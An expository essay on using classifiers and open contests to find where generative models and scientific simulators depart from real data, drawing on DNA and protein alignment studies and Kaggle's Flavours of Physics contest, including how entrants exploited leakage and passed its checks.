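# Open classification contests as a way to find what generative models get wrong

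## Telling generated data from real data: what a classifier can show

A generative model is a program that produces new data resembling a set of examples. Language models and image generators are the most familiar kinds, but scientists have long built simulators that also do this, producing artificial DNA sequences or particle collisions, for example. Each of these generators has reference data, the real or approved items that its output should resemble.

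People usually check a generator by picking some properties, such as sentence length or the energy of a particle, and comparing their values in the generated and real data. This only catches faults that somebody thought of beforehand. Another method is to train a classifier, a program that assigns each item to a class, to tell generated items from real ones. If it does better than guessing, the two sets differ somewhere, and the features (measurable properties) it uses are a clue to where. Biologists have done this with simulated alignments of DNA and protein sequences.

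In an open contest, outsiders would search for what a generative model gets wrong. The organisers publish labelled real and generated items, and anyone may submit a classifier. Each entry must include a feature description, which states in words or as a formula what property separates the two classes. The organisers then measure that property on fresh items. If the difference appears there too, they treat it as a candidate failure mode. A failure mode is a repeatable way in which the generator departs from its reference that matters for its use. The difference remains a candidate until someone has checked that it matters, because many real differences don't.

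Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning contests, already provides most of what such a contest needs. An organiser posts a problem, training data with the answers, and a scoring rule, and keeps the answers to a test set hidden. Entrants submit predictions or, in some contests, the program itself, which Kaggle runs on the hidden data without a network connection. A public leaderboard ranks entrants on part of the test data during the contest, and a private leaderboard based on the rest decides the prizes after the deadline. Many contests also ask for write-ups and code. In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, a handbook by contest organisers, Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues (2025) mention co-authorship of a scientific paper as an incentive alongside money.

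Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) think that open contests are the most rigorous form of evaluation available, as they argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. Their main worry is leakage, which is information in the data that makes it possible to get the answer without the skill the organisers want to test. A fixed public benchmark eventually leaks because new models train on it. In a contest, hundreds or thousands of teams work on a new task at the same time, without access to the test data. When something does leak, so many people are working on the data that somebody soon finds it and tells the rest.

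The authors have an obvious stake in the conclusion. They defend the ranking of models as fair, but a fair ranking does not make the entrants' explanations correct. Their most useful claim for finding defects is that the crowd regularly finds quirks that competent organisers had missed.

No known public contest has had the stated aim of finding a generator's unknown failures. In *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024), physicists submitted generators and the organisers supplied the classifiers, which is the reverse of what such a contest would need. The evidence therefore has to come from contests with other aims and from studies in which a single team trained the classifier.

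### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) build on a 2003 idea of the statistician Jerome Friedman and describe a version that uses a classifier. It has five steps. First, the tester labels the items by source and pools them. The tester then shuffles the pool and splits it into a training set and a test set, trains a classifier on the training set, and measures its accuracy on the test set. The last step is to calculate how often guessing would do as well. If the two distributions are identical, each answer has an even chance of being right, so the number of right answers among *n* test items follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

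There is a ceiling on the accuracy. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability density of an item *x* in the reference data and *q*(*x*) for its density in the generator's output. With equal classes, calling *x* real adds *p*(*x*)/2 to the expected accuracy and calling it generated adds *q*(*x*)/2. The best rule always takes the larger of the two, so the best accuracy is half the integral of max(*p*, *q*). Now max(*p*, *q*) equals (*p* + *q*)/2 + |*p* − *q*|/2. The first term integrates to 1. The second integrates to the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. So:

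$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \max(p,q)\,dx = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$$

The result is well known, and *Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls its version "folklore". *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) uses it as a bound. If any classifier has an expected accuracy of *a*, then the total variation distance (TV) is at least 2*a* − 1.

Most classifiers also give each item a score between 0 and 1, and the scores hold more than the accuracy does. Suppose that the score *C*(*x*) estimates the probability that *x* is real. With equal classes the ideal score is *p*/(*p* + *q*), and a line of algebra gives the density ratio, which is how much more probable the item is under the reference data than under the generator:

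$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{C(x)}{1 - C(x)}$$

A score of 0.5 means a ratio of 1, and a score of 0.9 means that the generator produces such items one-ninth as often as they occur in the real data. If the classes differ in size, multiplying the ratio by a known constant accounts for the difference, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out. Engineers can use the same ratio to correct a generator's output.

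### A generator that leaves out 2%

Suppose a generator matches its reference perfectly except that it never produces one kind of item, which makes up 2% of the real data. The two distributions differ most on the event "this item is of the missing kind", which has probability 2% in the real data and 0% in the generated data, so TV is 0.02 and the best possible accuracy is 51%. The best rule calls the missing kind real and everything else generated. It is right about all of the generated items and 2% of the real ones, which averages to 51%.

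By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a one-sided binomial test needs 6,765 test items to have an even chance of distinguishing 51% accuracy from 50% at the 5% significance level. A two-sided test needs about 9,600. Both figures apply only if someone has already built the ideal classifier.

Now suppose an entrant has named the feature. The organisers draw 250 new real items and 250 new generated ones and count the items of the missing kind in each set. They should expect five among the real items and none among the generated ones. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 for five against none and 0.06 for four against none. The chance of drawing at least five is 56%, so 500 items give a slightly better than even chance of a significant result. This is far fewer items than the binomial test needs, because only 1% of the pooled items carry the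 feature and the binomial test treats all the others as coin tosses.

| One-sided test | Items for a 50% chance of detection | Items for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, 51% against 50%, at the 5% level | 6,765 | about 15,500 |
| Named feature, 2% against 0%, at the 5% level | about 470 | about 670 |
| The same feature, as one of 100 descriptions under test | about 1,070 | about 1,370 |

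The last row shows the effect of accepting many entries. If entrants submit a hundred descriptions, about five useless ones could pass a 5% test by luck, so the organisers must divide the threshold by a hundred. Even then, testing the named feature takes about a sixth as many items as the accuracy test. The organisers must count the feature in items that the entrants have never had, because otherwise the description may fit only noise in the published data.

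Accuracy measures how often a difference between real and generated images appears, not how serious it is. If a generator never produces the 2% of real scans that show a rare tumour, a rule that detects only this fault is right 51% of the time on an equal mix of real and generated scans. If the real scans are saved as JPEG files and the generated ones as PNG files, a rule that reads the file type is right 100% of the time, even though the difference is harmless. An entrant who uses the file type then gains nothing on the leaderboard by also finding the missing tumours. A description of the features a classifier uses at least lets a person judge how serious the differences are.

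Sculley and colleagues report that combining the entries to a Kaggle contest brings little or no improvement over the top entries, and they infer that contests extract nearly all the signal in the data. That may well be right for prediction, but a fault like the missing 2% raises a classifier's accuracy by at most one percentage point, so several such faults could remain undiscovered even when combining entries barely helps.

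*How to Understand Limitations of Generative Networks* (Das, Favaro and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the missing-kind case, using simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. The researchers kept one copy of the data complete as a reference and deleted all jets above a certain mass from the other. They then trained classifiers on 100,000 jets from each copy. The AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other, was close to the chance level of 0.5. Yet the density ratios had a long tail of large values made up only of reference jets, and these were the heavy jets missing from the other copy.

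In *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, Michel and Näf (2020) give another example, a statistical one, of a classifier detecting a difference between two samples while its overall accuracy is close to chance. They made 1% of one sample odd and trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. With the usual cutoff score of 0.5, it classified 9,971 of 20,000 test items correctly, which is no better than guessing. When they moved the cutoff to 0.7, the forest flagged 75 items from the sample with the oddities and 13 from the other, for a p-value of 0.0009, although its overall accuracy was still only 50.3%.

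In both of those cases the researchers had planted the fault, but Das and colleagues also tested a working generator of collision events, in which a Z boson appears together with up to three jets. They gathered the events with extreme density ratios and went through a large set of physical quantities to see where those events clustered. The direction and mass of the weakest jet stood out. Physicists don't usually check that mass for this kind of generator, so the classifier led people to a fault outside the usual checks. Experts had to do the search, though, and the classifier's AUC would not have shown them where to look.

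### When a classifier does no better than chance

At an accuracy of 50%, the bound above shows only that the TV is at least zero, which is always true. A perfect generator would produce this result, but so would a poor classifier or a generator with severe memorisation, which reproduces items from its training data.

CaloChallenge has the clearest example of a classifier that was too weak. The generators in that contest imitate Geant4, a detailed simulator of how particles deposit energy in a detector. On the largest data set, the organisers first used a plain neural network, whose AUC varied across the entries. They then tested the same entries with a stronger network of a type built for images, and its AUC was 1 for all but the best three.

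What a classifier can detect also depends on its input. Michel and Näf start from the fact that summarizing data can never increase the total variation distance, so a classifier that works on summaries cannot use whatever they leave out. Raw data leave nothing out, but a classifier needs many more training examples to learn from them. *Denoising diffusion models with geometry adaptation for high fidelity calorimeter simulation* (2023), which introduced one of the three best CaloChallenge generators, reports similar AUC values for classifiers on full particle showers and on physicists' summary features. It concludes that the summaries capture most of the difference. But it also reports that the full-shower classifier overfitted, meaning that it learned chance patterns in its training set. With more data that classifier might have reached a higher AUC, which weakens the conclusion.

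Small data sets make both training and testing harder, because any item held out for testing can't be used for training. For this reason, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes accuracy-based tests as unsuitable for small samples. Ramdas (2016), however, finds in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* that in one idealised setting the test's power grows with the amount of data at the best possible rate, though it may fall short of the best test by a constant factor.

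Ultsch and Lötsch (2024), in *Augmenting small biomedical datasets using generative AI methods*, enlarge small sets of patient data by adding copies of each real record shifted slightly at random, within limits that a neural network helps to set. They report that random forests and support vector machines, two standard kinds of classifier, could not tell the new records from the old. The same classifiers separated the disease groups almost perfectly, so the code worked. But the evidence is thin. One of the two medical data sets had 97 people, with 293 measurements for each. Several of the balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) are exactly 0.5 with no spread over 100 runs, and a classifier that put every record in the same class would produce the same result. For the leukaemia data, the paper's table gives a support vector machine a balanced accuracy of 0.454,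 with an interval from 0.444 to 0.464, although the text says that every interval included 0.5. Neither classifier was given the distance to the nearest original record, which is the obvious feature to try because each new record is close to a real one.

Even a classifier that scores well above chance can understate how much generated data differ from real data. Graziani, Foncubierta and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery*, trained classifiers to tell real from synthetic data of four scientific kinds. Balanced accuracy was 65.9% for scientific text, 78.8% for molecules, 83.8% for gene activity in single cells and 85.5% for infrared spectra. They take these figures as a sign that synthetic data are hard to detect, and as a likely upper bound on accuracy in practice, where a detector would not have such complete labels. For judging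 the generators, however, the figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier could find differences that these ones missed. Leaving sampling error aside, 65.9% accuracy means that the total variation distance (TV) between the real and synthetic text is at least about 0.32.

A contest can reduce the risk of a weak classifier because many teams will try many designs and inputs, but the teams are still limited to the data the organisers have.

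### Failure mode, artefact or leakage

A confirmed feature can still come from three quite different places, and only one of them calls for a change to the generator.

Das and colleagues found that a generator of particle showers produced too few showers in which the last layer of the detector recorded no signal, and too many in which a single cell of that layer recorded a faint one. They suspect the cause is the noise they add during training, which can push a faint signal just over or just under the detection threshold. The fault is repeatable and distorts the physics, and the builders can change the noise that probably causes it.

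An artefact is a difference that comes from how people collected, formatted or processed the data. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found the JPEG artefact described above in GenImage, a large public data set for training detectors of AI-made images, and in most of the similar data sets it examined. To test whether detectors relied on this artefact, the researchers gave uncompressed real photographs of faces to a detector trained on GenImage. It classified 80.5% of them as real. That figure rose to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression, although only the compression had changed. When the researchers removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data, accuracy on images from generators not used in training rose by more than 11 percentage points.

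Sculley and colleagues describe leakage in a Kaggle contest on the search for alien radio signals. The organisers had processed the files in order of their class and had not reset the timestamps, so entrants could get the answers from the file dates instead of the signals. The standard precaution is to put the test files in random order, as *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) advises, and to remove such metadata.

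That contest also had an artefact, which made it the closest thing in Kaggle's record to an accidental trial of the open-contest idea. The organisers had added synthetic "alien" signals to real telescope recordings, taking care to match the averages and the spread. But the code for the synthetic signals stored numbers in 16 bits, while the recordings used 32, and the rounding left a minute difference. The contestants found this difference, which the organisers had missed, and it was enough to tell the generated data from the real data.

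Separating artefacts from failure modes usually requires giving both classes the same processing and checking whether the difference remains. Recognising a difference as a trace of compression is not enough, because an image generator trained on JPEG files can learn to reproduce such traces, as Grommelt and colleagues note. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses the generated images to about the same quality as the real ones. It also uses generated images made from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that a classifier cannot separate the classes by subject matter either.

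The same mismatch of file formats still causes problems. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that, because of the mismatch, seemed implausibly to get better on GenImage when the images were of lower quality. Correcting for the mismatch changed the trend with compression. The large differences between generators remained, including one family of image models on which a detector did worse than chance, so the file format could not have caused them.

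## Simulated DNA and protein alignments, tested and then improved

Evolutionary biologists have carried out most of the steps of an open contest, but without involving the public. Two research groups built classifiers to tell simulated genetic data from real data, and worked out which features the classifiers used. Two and a half years later, another researcher changed the simulation and tested the old classifiers on the new simulated data.

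### Why biologists simulate alignments

The data are multiple sequence alignments, which are tables of DNA or protein sequences with a row for each species and a column, called a site, for each position. DNA has four letters and protein has twenty, one for each amino acid. Sequences gain and lose letters as they evolve, so alignment software inserts gaps to put letters with a common origin in the same column. *Novel Applications of Machine Learning and Data Science Methods in Evolutionary Genomics* (Haag, 2025) gives an example with four species and nine sites. The first site is invariant, meaning all four species have the same letter there. The third and fifth sites both read G, A, A, C from top to bottom. Programs infer the species' family tree from patterns like these.

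Such a program is hard to check on real data because the true history of the sequences is almost always unknown, as *Efficient algorithms for simulating sequences along a phylogenetic tree* points out. Biologists therefore simulate alignments whose true history they know. The simulator starts with one sequence at the root of a given tree and randomly changes its letters along the branches. Wherever the tree forks, it makes two copies, which then change independently. The sequences at the tips form the alignment.

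A model of evolution sets the odds of each change. In the simplest one for DNA, which Jukes and Cantor proposed in 1969, every letter is equally likely to turn into any other. If a branch has length *t*, measured in expected changes per site, the probability that a site has different letters at its two ends is

$$P = \tfrac{3}{4}\left(1 - e^{-4t/3}\right)$$

The formula does not include the site's position in the sequence. More complex models let some sites change faster than others, but they usually assign the speeds at random, so a fast site is no more likely than a slow one to have a fast neighbour.

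More recently, simulated alignments have also become training data for neural networks, as Schmidt, Bui and Ly-Trong (2025) mention in *Simulating sequence alignments*, their tutorial for the simulator AliSim. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) uses AliSim to make training alignments of 25 to 65 species, some of them under the Jukes–Cantor model. Braichenko, Borges and Kosiol (2025) warn in a review, *Phylogenetic Methods Meet Deep Learning*, that a network trained on unrealistic alignments may do badly on real ones. *Performance assessment of phylogenetic inference tools using PhyloSmew* compares three ordinary tree-building programs on about 20,000 simulated and 5,000 real alignments, and reports that their accuracy also differs substantially between the two kinds.

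### Two classifiers for the same data

In *Simulations of Sequence Evolution*, Trost, Haag and colleagues (2023) measured how realistic simulated alignments are. Their real DNA alignments came from TreeBASE, which collects alignments from published studies, and their real protein alignments came from HOGENOM, which holds families of related proteins. For each real DNA alignment, they estimated the tree and model settings that made it most probable, then used AliSim to simulate a new alignment from them. The simulated proteins also followed trees estimated from real alignments, so a classifier could not succeed just by detecting implausible, made-up trees.

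By repeating this with different models, they made 15 simulated collections, seven of DNA and eight of protein. Twelve of the collections have no gaps. For comparison with these, the researchers deleted every column containing a gap from the real alignments, which left 7,637 DNA alignments and 6,971 protein alignments. This shortened the DNA alignments by about 55%.

According to Haag's thesis, Johanna Trost, in Lyon, built the neural networks, while Haag, in Heidelberg, built the other classifiers with a colleague, Dimitri Höhler, who contributed some of the features. Trost and Höhler had made the simulated data together. So the two groups developed their methods independently, but any artefact in the shared data could have misled both of them.

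The Heidelberg classifiers were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their input was up to 23 hand-made features of each alignment, including the share of invariant sites, several measures of how varied the letters are within a column, and the branch lengths of the family tree that a standard program infers from the alignment. Six more features measured how randomly the changes are spread along the sequence.

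The Lyon network received only the proportion of each letter at each site, not which species had which letter. The protein version processed one site at a time and averaged the results over the alignment. It was tiny by current standards, with 4,831 parameters. The DNA version had 23,021 parameters and processed three neighbouring sites at once, because DNA codes for amino acids in groups of three letters.

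Trost began by deleting the first two sites of the real protein alignments, because real proteins typically start with the amino acid methionine and the simulations don't account for this. The simulator is wrong to omit the methionine, but everybody knew about that fault, and such an obvious difference, like a difference in file type, could have hidden the less obvious ones.

The researchers trained a separate pair of classifiers for each collection. They tested each classifier in ten rounds, holding out a different tenth of the alignments each time. The table gives the balanced accuracies for 11 of the 15 collections.

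| Simulated data | Boosted trees | Network |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, all changes equally likely (Jukes–Cantor) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DNA, separate rates for each pair of letters | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The same, with faster and slower sites | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| The same, with some sites that never change | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| The same, with gaps copied from real alignments | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| The same, with simulated gaps instead | 0.94 | 0.97 |
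| Protein, all changes equally likely | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Protein, rates estimated from a large database | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The same, with 60 amino-acid profiles | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The same, with 256 profiles instead | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 256 profiles, varying speeds and simulated gaps | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Across all 15 collections the network's accuracy ranged from 0.93 to 0.9996, and the boosted trees scored at least 0.98 on every protein collection. The network's figures may be slightly too high, because Trost used the same held-out alignments to decide when to stop training and to measure the accuracy, but this can't explain accuracies this high. An accuracy of 0.93 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.86, so even the DNA simulation on which the network was least accurate is very far from its reference.

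### Rates that vary too evenly

The most important feature in the boosted trees was based on a 2022 report by Bricout and colleagues that evolution is not uniform along real protein sequences, although simulators commonly model it as uniform. To measure this variation, the Heidelberg group inferred a tree for each alignment and counted how many changes each site must have gone through. They then ran the list of counts through a program for testing random number generators.

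One of that program's outputs is the serial correlation coefficient, which measures how far each number resembles the next. For *n* numbers *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, with the last one followed by the first, it is

$$\text{SCC} = \frac{n\sum m_i m_{i+1} - \left(\sum m_i\right)^2}{n\sum m_i^2 - \left(\sum m_i\right)^2}$$

If six sites have 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3 changes, the coefficient is 1/3. If the same counts alternate (0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3), it is −1. Only the order differs, so the coefficient captures information that no average over the alignment could capture.

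It was the most important feature for 14 of the 15 collections and the second most important for the remaining one. Real alignments had much higher values of it than simulated ones. In real sequences, fast-evolving sites tend to lie near other fast-evolving sites, and the simulators did not reproduce this.

The group then retrained the boosted trees without the six randomness features. Accuracy fell for every collection, and on the two most complex DNA models without gaps it fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and 0.61. This is discouraging for open contests, because most of the success on those two collections came from detecting a fault that biologists had already described. The general-purpose features, which were not designed to find any particular fault, helped little there. The classifiers were still useful for confirming the known fault and showing how large it is.

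Without the randomness features, smaller differences became visible. Real alignments had more invariant sites than simulated ones, even under the model with a setting for them. Real alignments were also more ambiguous. When the researchers quickly inferred 100 trees from the same alignment, the trees disagreed with one another more if the alignment was real. This probably matters in practice, because it suggests that simulated alignments are an easier test for tree-building programs than real ones. Both differences shrank as the DNA models became more complex.

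### What each classifier missed

The two classifiers disagreed most about the DNA collection with copied gaps. The researchers made this collection by simulating alignments as before and then cutting gaps into them where the real alignments had gaps. The boosted trees scored only 0.77 on it and the network scored 0.97, which give lower bounds of 0.54 and 0.94 on the total variation distance. Working alone, the Heidelberg group would have had good reason to think that copying the gaps had made the simulation much more realistic, but the network found the alignments slightly easier to recognise than before.

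The researchers investigated the low score and found that changes cluster at the two ends of the real alignments. The changes also cluster there in the collection with copied gaps, but not in the one with simulated gaps. The simulator places changes without regard to position, so the clustering must have come from the copied gaps. Copying the gaps had partly hidden the unevenness that the boosted trees relied on, without improving the model of evolution.

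For proteins, the two classifiers could find different things because each could use information that the other could not. The protein network handled each site separately and averaged the results, so shuffling the columns of an alignment would not have changed its answer, and it cannot have used the serial correlation. The boosted trees had no feature that recorded how common each amino acid is, which is the property the network's success pointed to.

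The network did better when it averaged over the whole alignment than when it used local maxima, which suggested to Trost that some property of the whole alignment distinguished the simulations from real data. She guessed that it was the overall mix of letters, and tested this by training a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on only the average composition of each alignment. The regression reached balanced accuracies above 0.94 on the protein models with many amino-acid profiles. Its accuracy also rose with the network's across the collections, with a squared correlation of 0.85.

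The wrong composition was a surprise, unlike the uneven rates. One of the models with this fault uses 256 profiles that its makers derived from HOGENOM, the database that supplied the real proteins, and Trost and colleagues could not explain the mismatch. This is the study's best example of a classifier helping people find a fault they had not been looking for, though a person still needed a hypothesis to get from the network's score to a description of the feature.

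We have no such description for DNA. The same logistic regression scored 0.51 on the most complex DNA model without gaps, so the DNA network cannot have relied on overall composition. It may have used the mix of letters at single sites. Because it took in three neighbouring sites at a time, it may also have picked up some of the same unevenness as the boosted trees. The network was the stronger classifier on most of the DNA collections, but someone who wants to repair the simulator can learn from its score of 0.94 or 0.97 only that something is wrong.

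The results from both classifiers support the conclusion that all 15 simulations are recognisable, but they don't give a consistent ranking. The boosted trees were least accurate on the DNA collection with copied gaps, which makes it the most realistic by that measure, while the network was least accurate on a plain model without gaps.

### Ruling out artefacts

The researchers checked several ways in which making or processing the data could have produced some of these differences. To test for a quirk of AliSim, they ran the protein network trained on the 256-profile model on alignments from another simulator that uses the same model. The network still scored 0.99. Another concern was that the same program had inferred most of the trees used in the simulations and measured the branch lengths that served as features. Leaving those features out made little difference, with the largest drop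 being from 0.77 to 0.74.

They also asked whether the unevenness in real DNA might come from protein-coding genes. Such genes contain few stop codons, the three-letter groups that end a protein, but TreeBASE had no excess of alignments with so few.

Two possible artefacts remain. First, for the network, Trost deleted every column in which a real sequence had an ambiguous letter, which for DNA meant 13% of the sites in 6,117 alignments. Simulated sequences have no ambiguous letters, so this step changed only the real alignments. Second, real alignments contain mistakes made by alignment software, while AliSim produces simulated sequences that are already perfectly aligned. Badly aligned letters look like a stretch of fast evolution, so alignment errors could account for some of the clustering in real data. To find out how much, someone could strip the gaps from the simulated sequences, align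 them with the usual software and measure the serial correlation again.

### More complex models, little more realism

Trost and colleagues expected the classifiers to do worse as the models became more complex. On DNA this was roughly true of the boosted trees, whose accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.89 over the models without gaps. The network's accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.93 once each pair of letters had its own rate, but it didn't fall further with the next two refinements. On proteins the result was nearly the opposite of what they expected. The network's accuracy was lowest, at 0.95, on the widely used LG model, and higher on the more elaborate models that give different sites different amino-acid profiles.

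The procedure may explain part of this. For the protein collections without gaps, the researchers had inferred all the trees under the LG model, and such trees tend to have branches that are too short for the elaborate models. But the variety of amino acids at each site, which short branches ought to reduce, looked more realistic under the elaborate models than under LG. It seems the elaborate models improved this property, which biologists care about, while the overall composition stayed wrong or got worse, and the network's accuracy depended mostly on composition.

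The researchers warn that fooling a classifier is necessary for realism but not sufficient. Several times during development, their network's accuracy was low, then rose after they changed the learning rate, the number of filters or the way it averaged. If they had stopped before making those changes, they would have overstated how realistic their simulator was.

Both classifiers did worse on alignments that carry little information, such as those of genes that have hardly changed between species. When all the rows are nearly identical, there is little for a simulator to get wrong, so a collection with many such alignments will make any simulator look better.

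### A new simulation and new classifiers

Haag suggests two ways to improve the simulations. One is to simulate the regions that code for proteins with models that treat DNA in groups of three letters. The other is to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. This network would not need to assume even rates, but it would have to produce alignments that fit a given tree, which Haag regards as a major challenge. In September 2025, Braichenko and colleagues knew of no simulator based on machine learning that had closed the gap between simulated and real alignments.

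Zeng's *SimTeller*, a thesis from the Australian National University dated July 2026, took a different approach and simulated only DNA. Its simulations start from an ancestral sequence that a program has reconstructed from the real alignment, rather than from random letters. They also use mixture models, which let different sites evolve by different rules. To do this on a large scale, Zeng built a database of model settings and ancestral sequences for 30,773 real DNA alignments.

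Trost published the code for her networks as Seqsharp, so Zeng could try them on the new alignments. The networks generally failed to classify the alignments effectively, which Zeng takes as a sign that the gap between simulated and real data has narrowed.

That is a reasonable reading, but a classifier can also fail because it has learned the traces of one particular simulation and is then tested on another. The Lyon experiments are some evidence against this explanation. The protein network that scored 0.99 on another program's alignments also scored 0.98 when the number of profiles rose from 256 to 4,096, so the networks can handle at least some changes to the simulation. Zeng's changes probably affected something that the Seqsharp classifiers relied on, but only classifiers trained on the new data can show how much of the difference has gone.

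Zeng trained such classifiers, again both a neural network and boosted trees, and named them SimTeller. The thesis's abstract describes them as more robust than Seqsharp and better at generalising to independent test data, but gives no accuracies. Zeng also recommends them as possible tools for judging how realistic a simulation is. They would be of little use for this if they could not tell the improved alignments from real ones, so a detectable difference probably remains.

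It is also unclear whether Zeng chose the changes in response to the features that the earlier classifiers had exposed. The abstract gives a general reason, that existing simulations simplify evolution too much. Starting from a reconstructed ancestor gives the letters a realistic order, which might remove whatever the DNA network had detected in groups of three sites, but it does not determine which sites change afterwards. Mixture models allow some sites to change faster than others, but they normally assign each site to a class independently of its neighbours. Unless the new workflow adds something else, fast sites will still not cluster, and clustering was the most important feature in 14 of the 15 collections. Anyone with the improved alignments could check this by calculating their serial correlation coefficients.

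## Kaggle's Flavours of Physics contest and the errors of a particle simulation

The biologists trained classifiers to recognise simulated data. The organisers of Flavours of Physics, a Kaggle contest that ran from July to October 2015, tried to block this because it was a shortcut in a different task. The contest shows what entrants do with a simulator's errors when only the score counts.

### Simulated signal and real background

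The contest came from LHCb, an experiment at CERN that records the particles produced when protons collide. Its physicists were looking for a tau, a heavy relative of the electron, that decays into three muons, which are also relatives of the electron but lighter than the tau. When it announced the prizes, LHCb explained that the standard theory of particles forbids this decay, so observing it would reveal new physics. Nobody had seen the decay, and Chrząszcz (2015), in *τ → µµµ in LHCb*, put LHCb's own upper limit on its rate at about 5 in every 100 million tau decays.

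Entrants had to write a classifier that separates these decays, the signal, from similar-looking events, the background. In much of the background, the detector has mistaken another particle for a muon. Each event came with more than 40 features, such as the momentum of each muon and the distance the supposed tau had travelled. In the training data, every background event came from real LHCb data, but every signal event was simulated because no real examples existed. A classifier could therefore score well just by detecting the simulator's mistakes.

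The organisers already knew about some of the simulation's errors. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, give the example of the feature min_ANNmuon, which comes from a neural network LHCb uses to identify muons. The organisers told entrants not to train on it and left it out of the test data. Chrząszcz, who helped run the contest, mentioned two more errors in a talk at Kaggle while it was under way. The simulation had the wrong precision for mass measurements, and Pythia, the program that generates the collisions, produced taus from the wrong mix of parent particles. LHCb had corrected the mix by simulating each source of taus separately and combining them in the right proportions.

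### The agreement test and the mass test

To catch classifiers that relied on simulation errors, the organisers used a second decay as a control. In this decay, a particle called the D<sub>s</sub> meson turns into two muons and a pion. Physicists know this decay well, it looks much like the signal, and LHCb had both real and simulated examples of it. A classifier that does not rely on the simulator's errors should give the real and simulated control events similar scores.

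The agreement test measured this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible cutoff, it compares the share *F* of simulated control events that score below the cutoff with the share of real ones, and takes the largest difference:

$$\text{KS} = \max_t \left|F_{\text{simulated}}(t) - F_{\text{real}}(t)\right|$$

An entry had to stay below 0.09. This meant that, with equal numbers of real and simulated control events, someone using a cutoff on the entry's score to guess whether an event was simulated would be right less than 54.5% of the time.

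LHCb needs this agreement because it has to estimate what share of real signal events a classifier would keep, without having any. Chrząszcz's talk gives the method. Writing ε for the share of events kept, LHCb takes the share of simulated signal and corrects it with the control decay:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{signal}}^{\text{real}} \approx \varepsilon_{\text{signal}}^{\text{simulated}} \times \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{control}}^{\text{real}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{control}}^{\text{simulated}}}$$

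Suppose a classifier keeps 40% of the simulated signal, 50% of the simulated control events and 45% of the real ones. The estimate for real signal is then 36% (40% × 45/50). This correction is right only if the simulator's errors affect both decays in the same way.

The other test checked whether a classifier's scores depended on mass. Physicists plot the masses of the events a classifier selects and look for a peak at the mass of the tau, about 1,777 MeV. A classifier that gives higher scores to events near that mass can create a peak from background alone. So the organisers divided the events into mass ranges and compared the distribution of scores in each range with the distribution over all events. They used the Cramér–von Mises distance, which averages the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. The mean distance over the ranges had to be below 0.002.

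Only entries that passed both tests received a score. The score was a weighted AUC, with a maximum of 1, that gave most weight to a classifier's performance when it lets very little background through.

### How entrants got round the tests

The contest attracted 673 teams and 10,124 entries, according to the organisers' summary, *"Flavours of Physics" challenge*, by Likhomanenko, Chrząszcz and colleagues. The top teams on the private leaderboard scored a perfect 1.0.

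The biggest giveaway in the data came from how the organisers selected the background, not from the simulator. They took the background from events with masses above or below the tau's, because real events at the tau's mass might include the decay they were looking for. This left a gap in the background where all the signal lay, which caused leakage, since an event's mass showed whether it was signal or background. The organisers removed the mass from the test data, but anyone who knew a little physics could calculate it from the muons' momenta, or from the tau's lifetime and flight distance. Entrants were discussing such calculations on the contest's forum from early September.

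*Data Doping Solution for "Flavour of Physics" challenge* (Gaitan, 2016) shows how much the mass helped classification. Leaving the two tests aside, boosted trees scored 0.9998 with two calculated versions of the mass, but only 0.85 with the raw quantities used to calculate it, because the mass changes those quantities by about one part in 2,500, too little for the trees to detect. As with the serial correlation in the DNA study, someone who knew the field had to supply the decisive feature.

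A classifier that relies heavily on the mass should fail the mass test, and one that relies heavily on simulation errors should fail the agreement test. Entrants found several ways to pass both tests.

*Pitfalls of evaluating a classifier's performance in high energy physics applications* (Louppe and Head, 2016) describes a way to exploit simulation errors and still pass the agreement test. The entrant trains one classifier to recognise control events, which is easy because their mass is different, and another to separate signal from background by any means, including simulation errors. Events that look like control events get random scores, and the rest get scores from the second classifier. The entry passes the test because random scores look the same for real and simulated events. Louppe and Head entered outside the competition and held first place for about a month.

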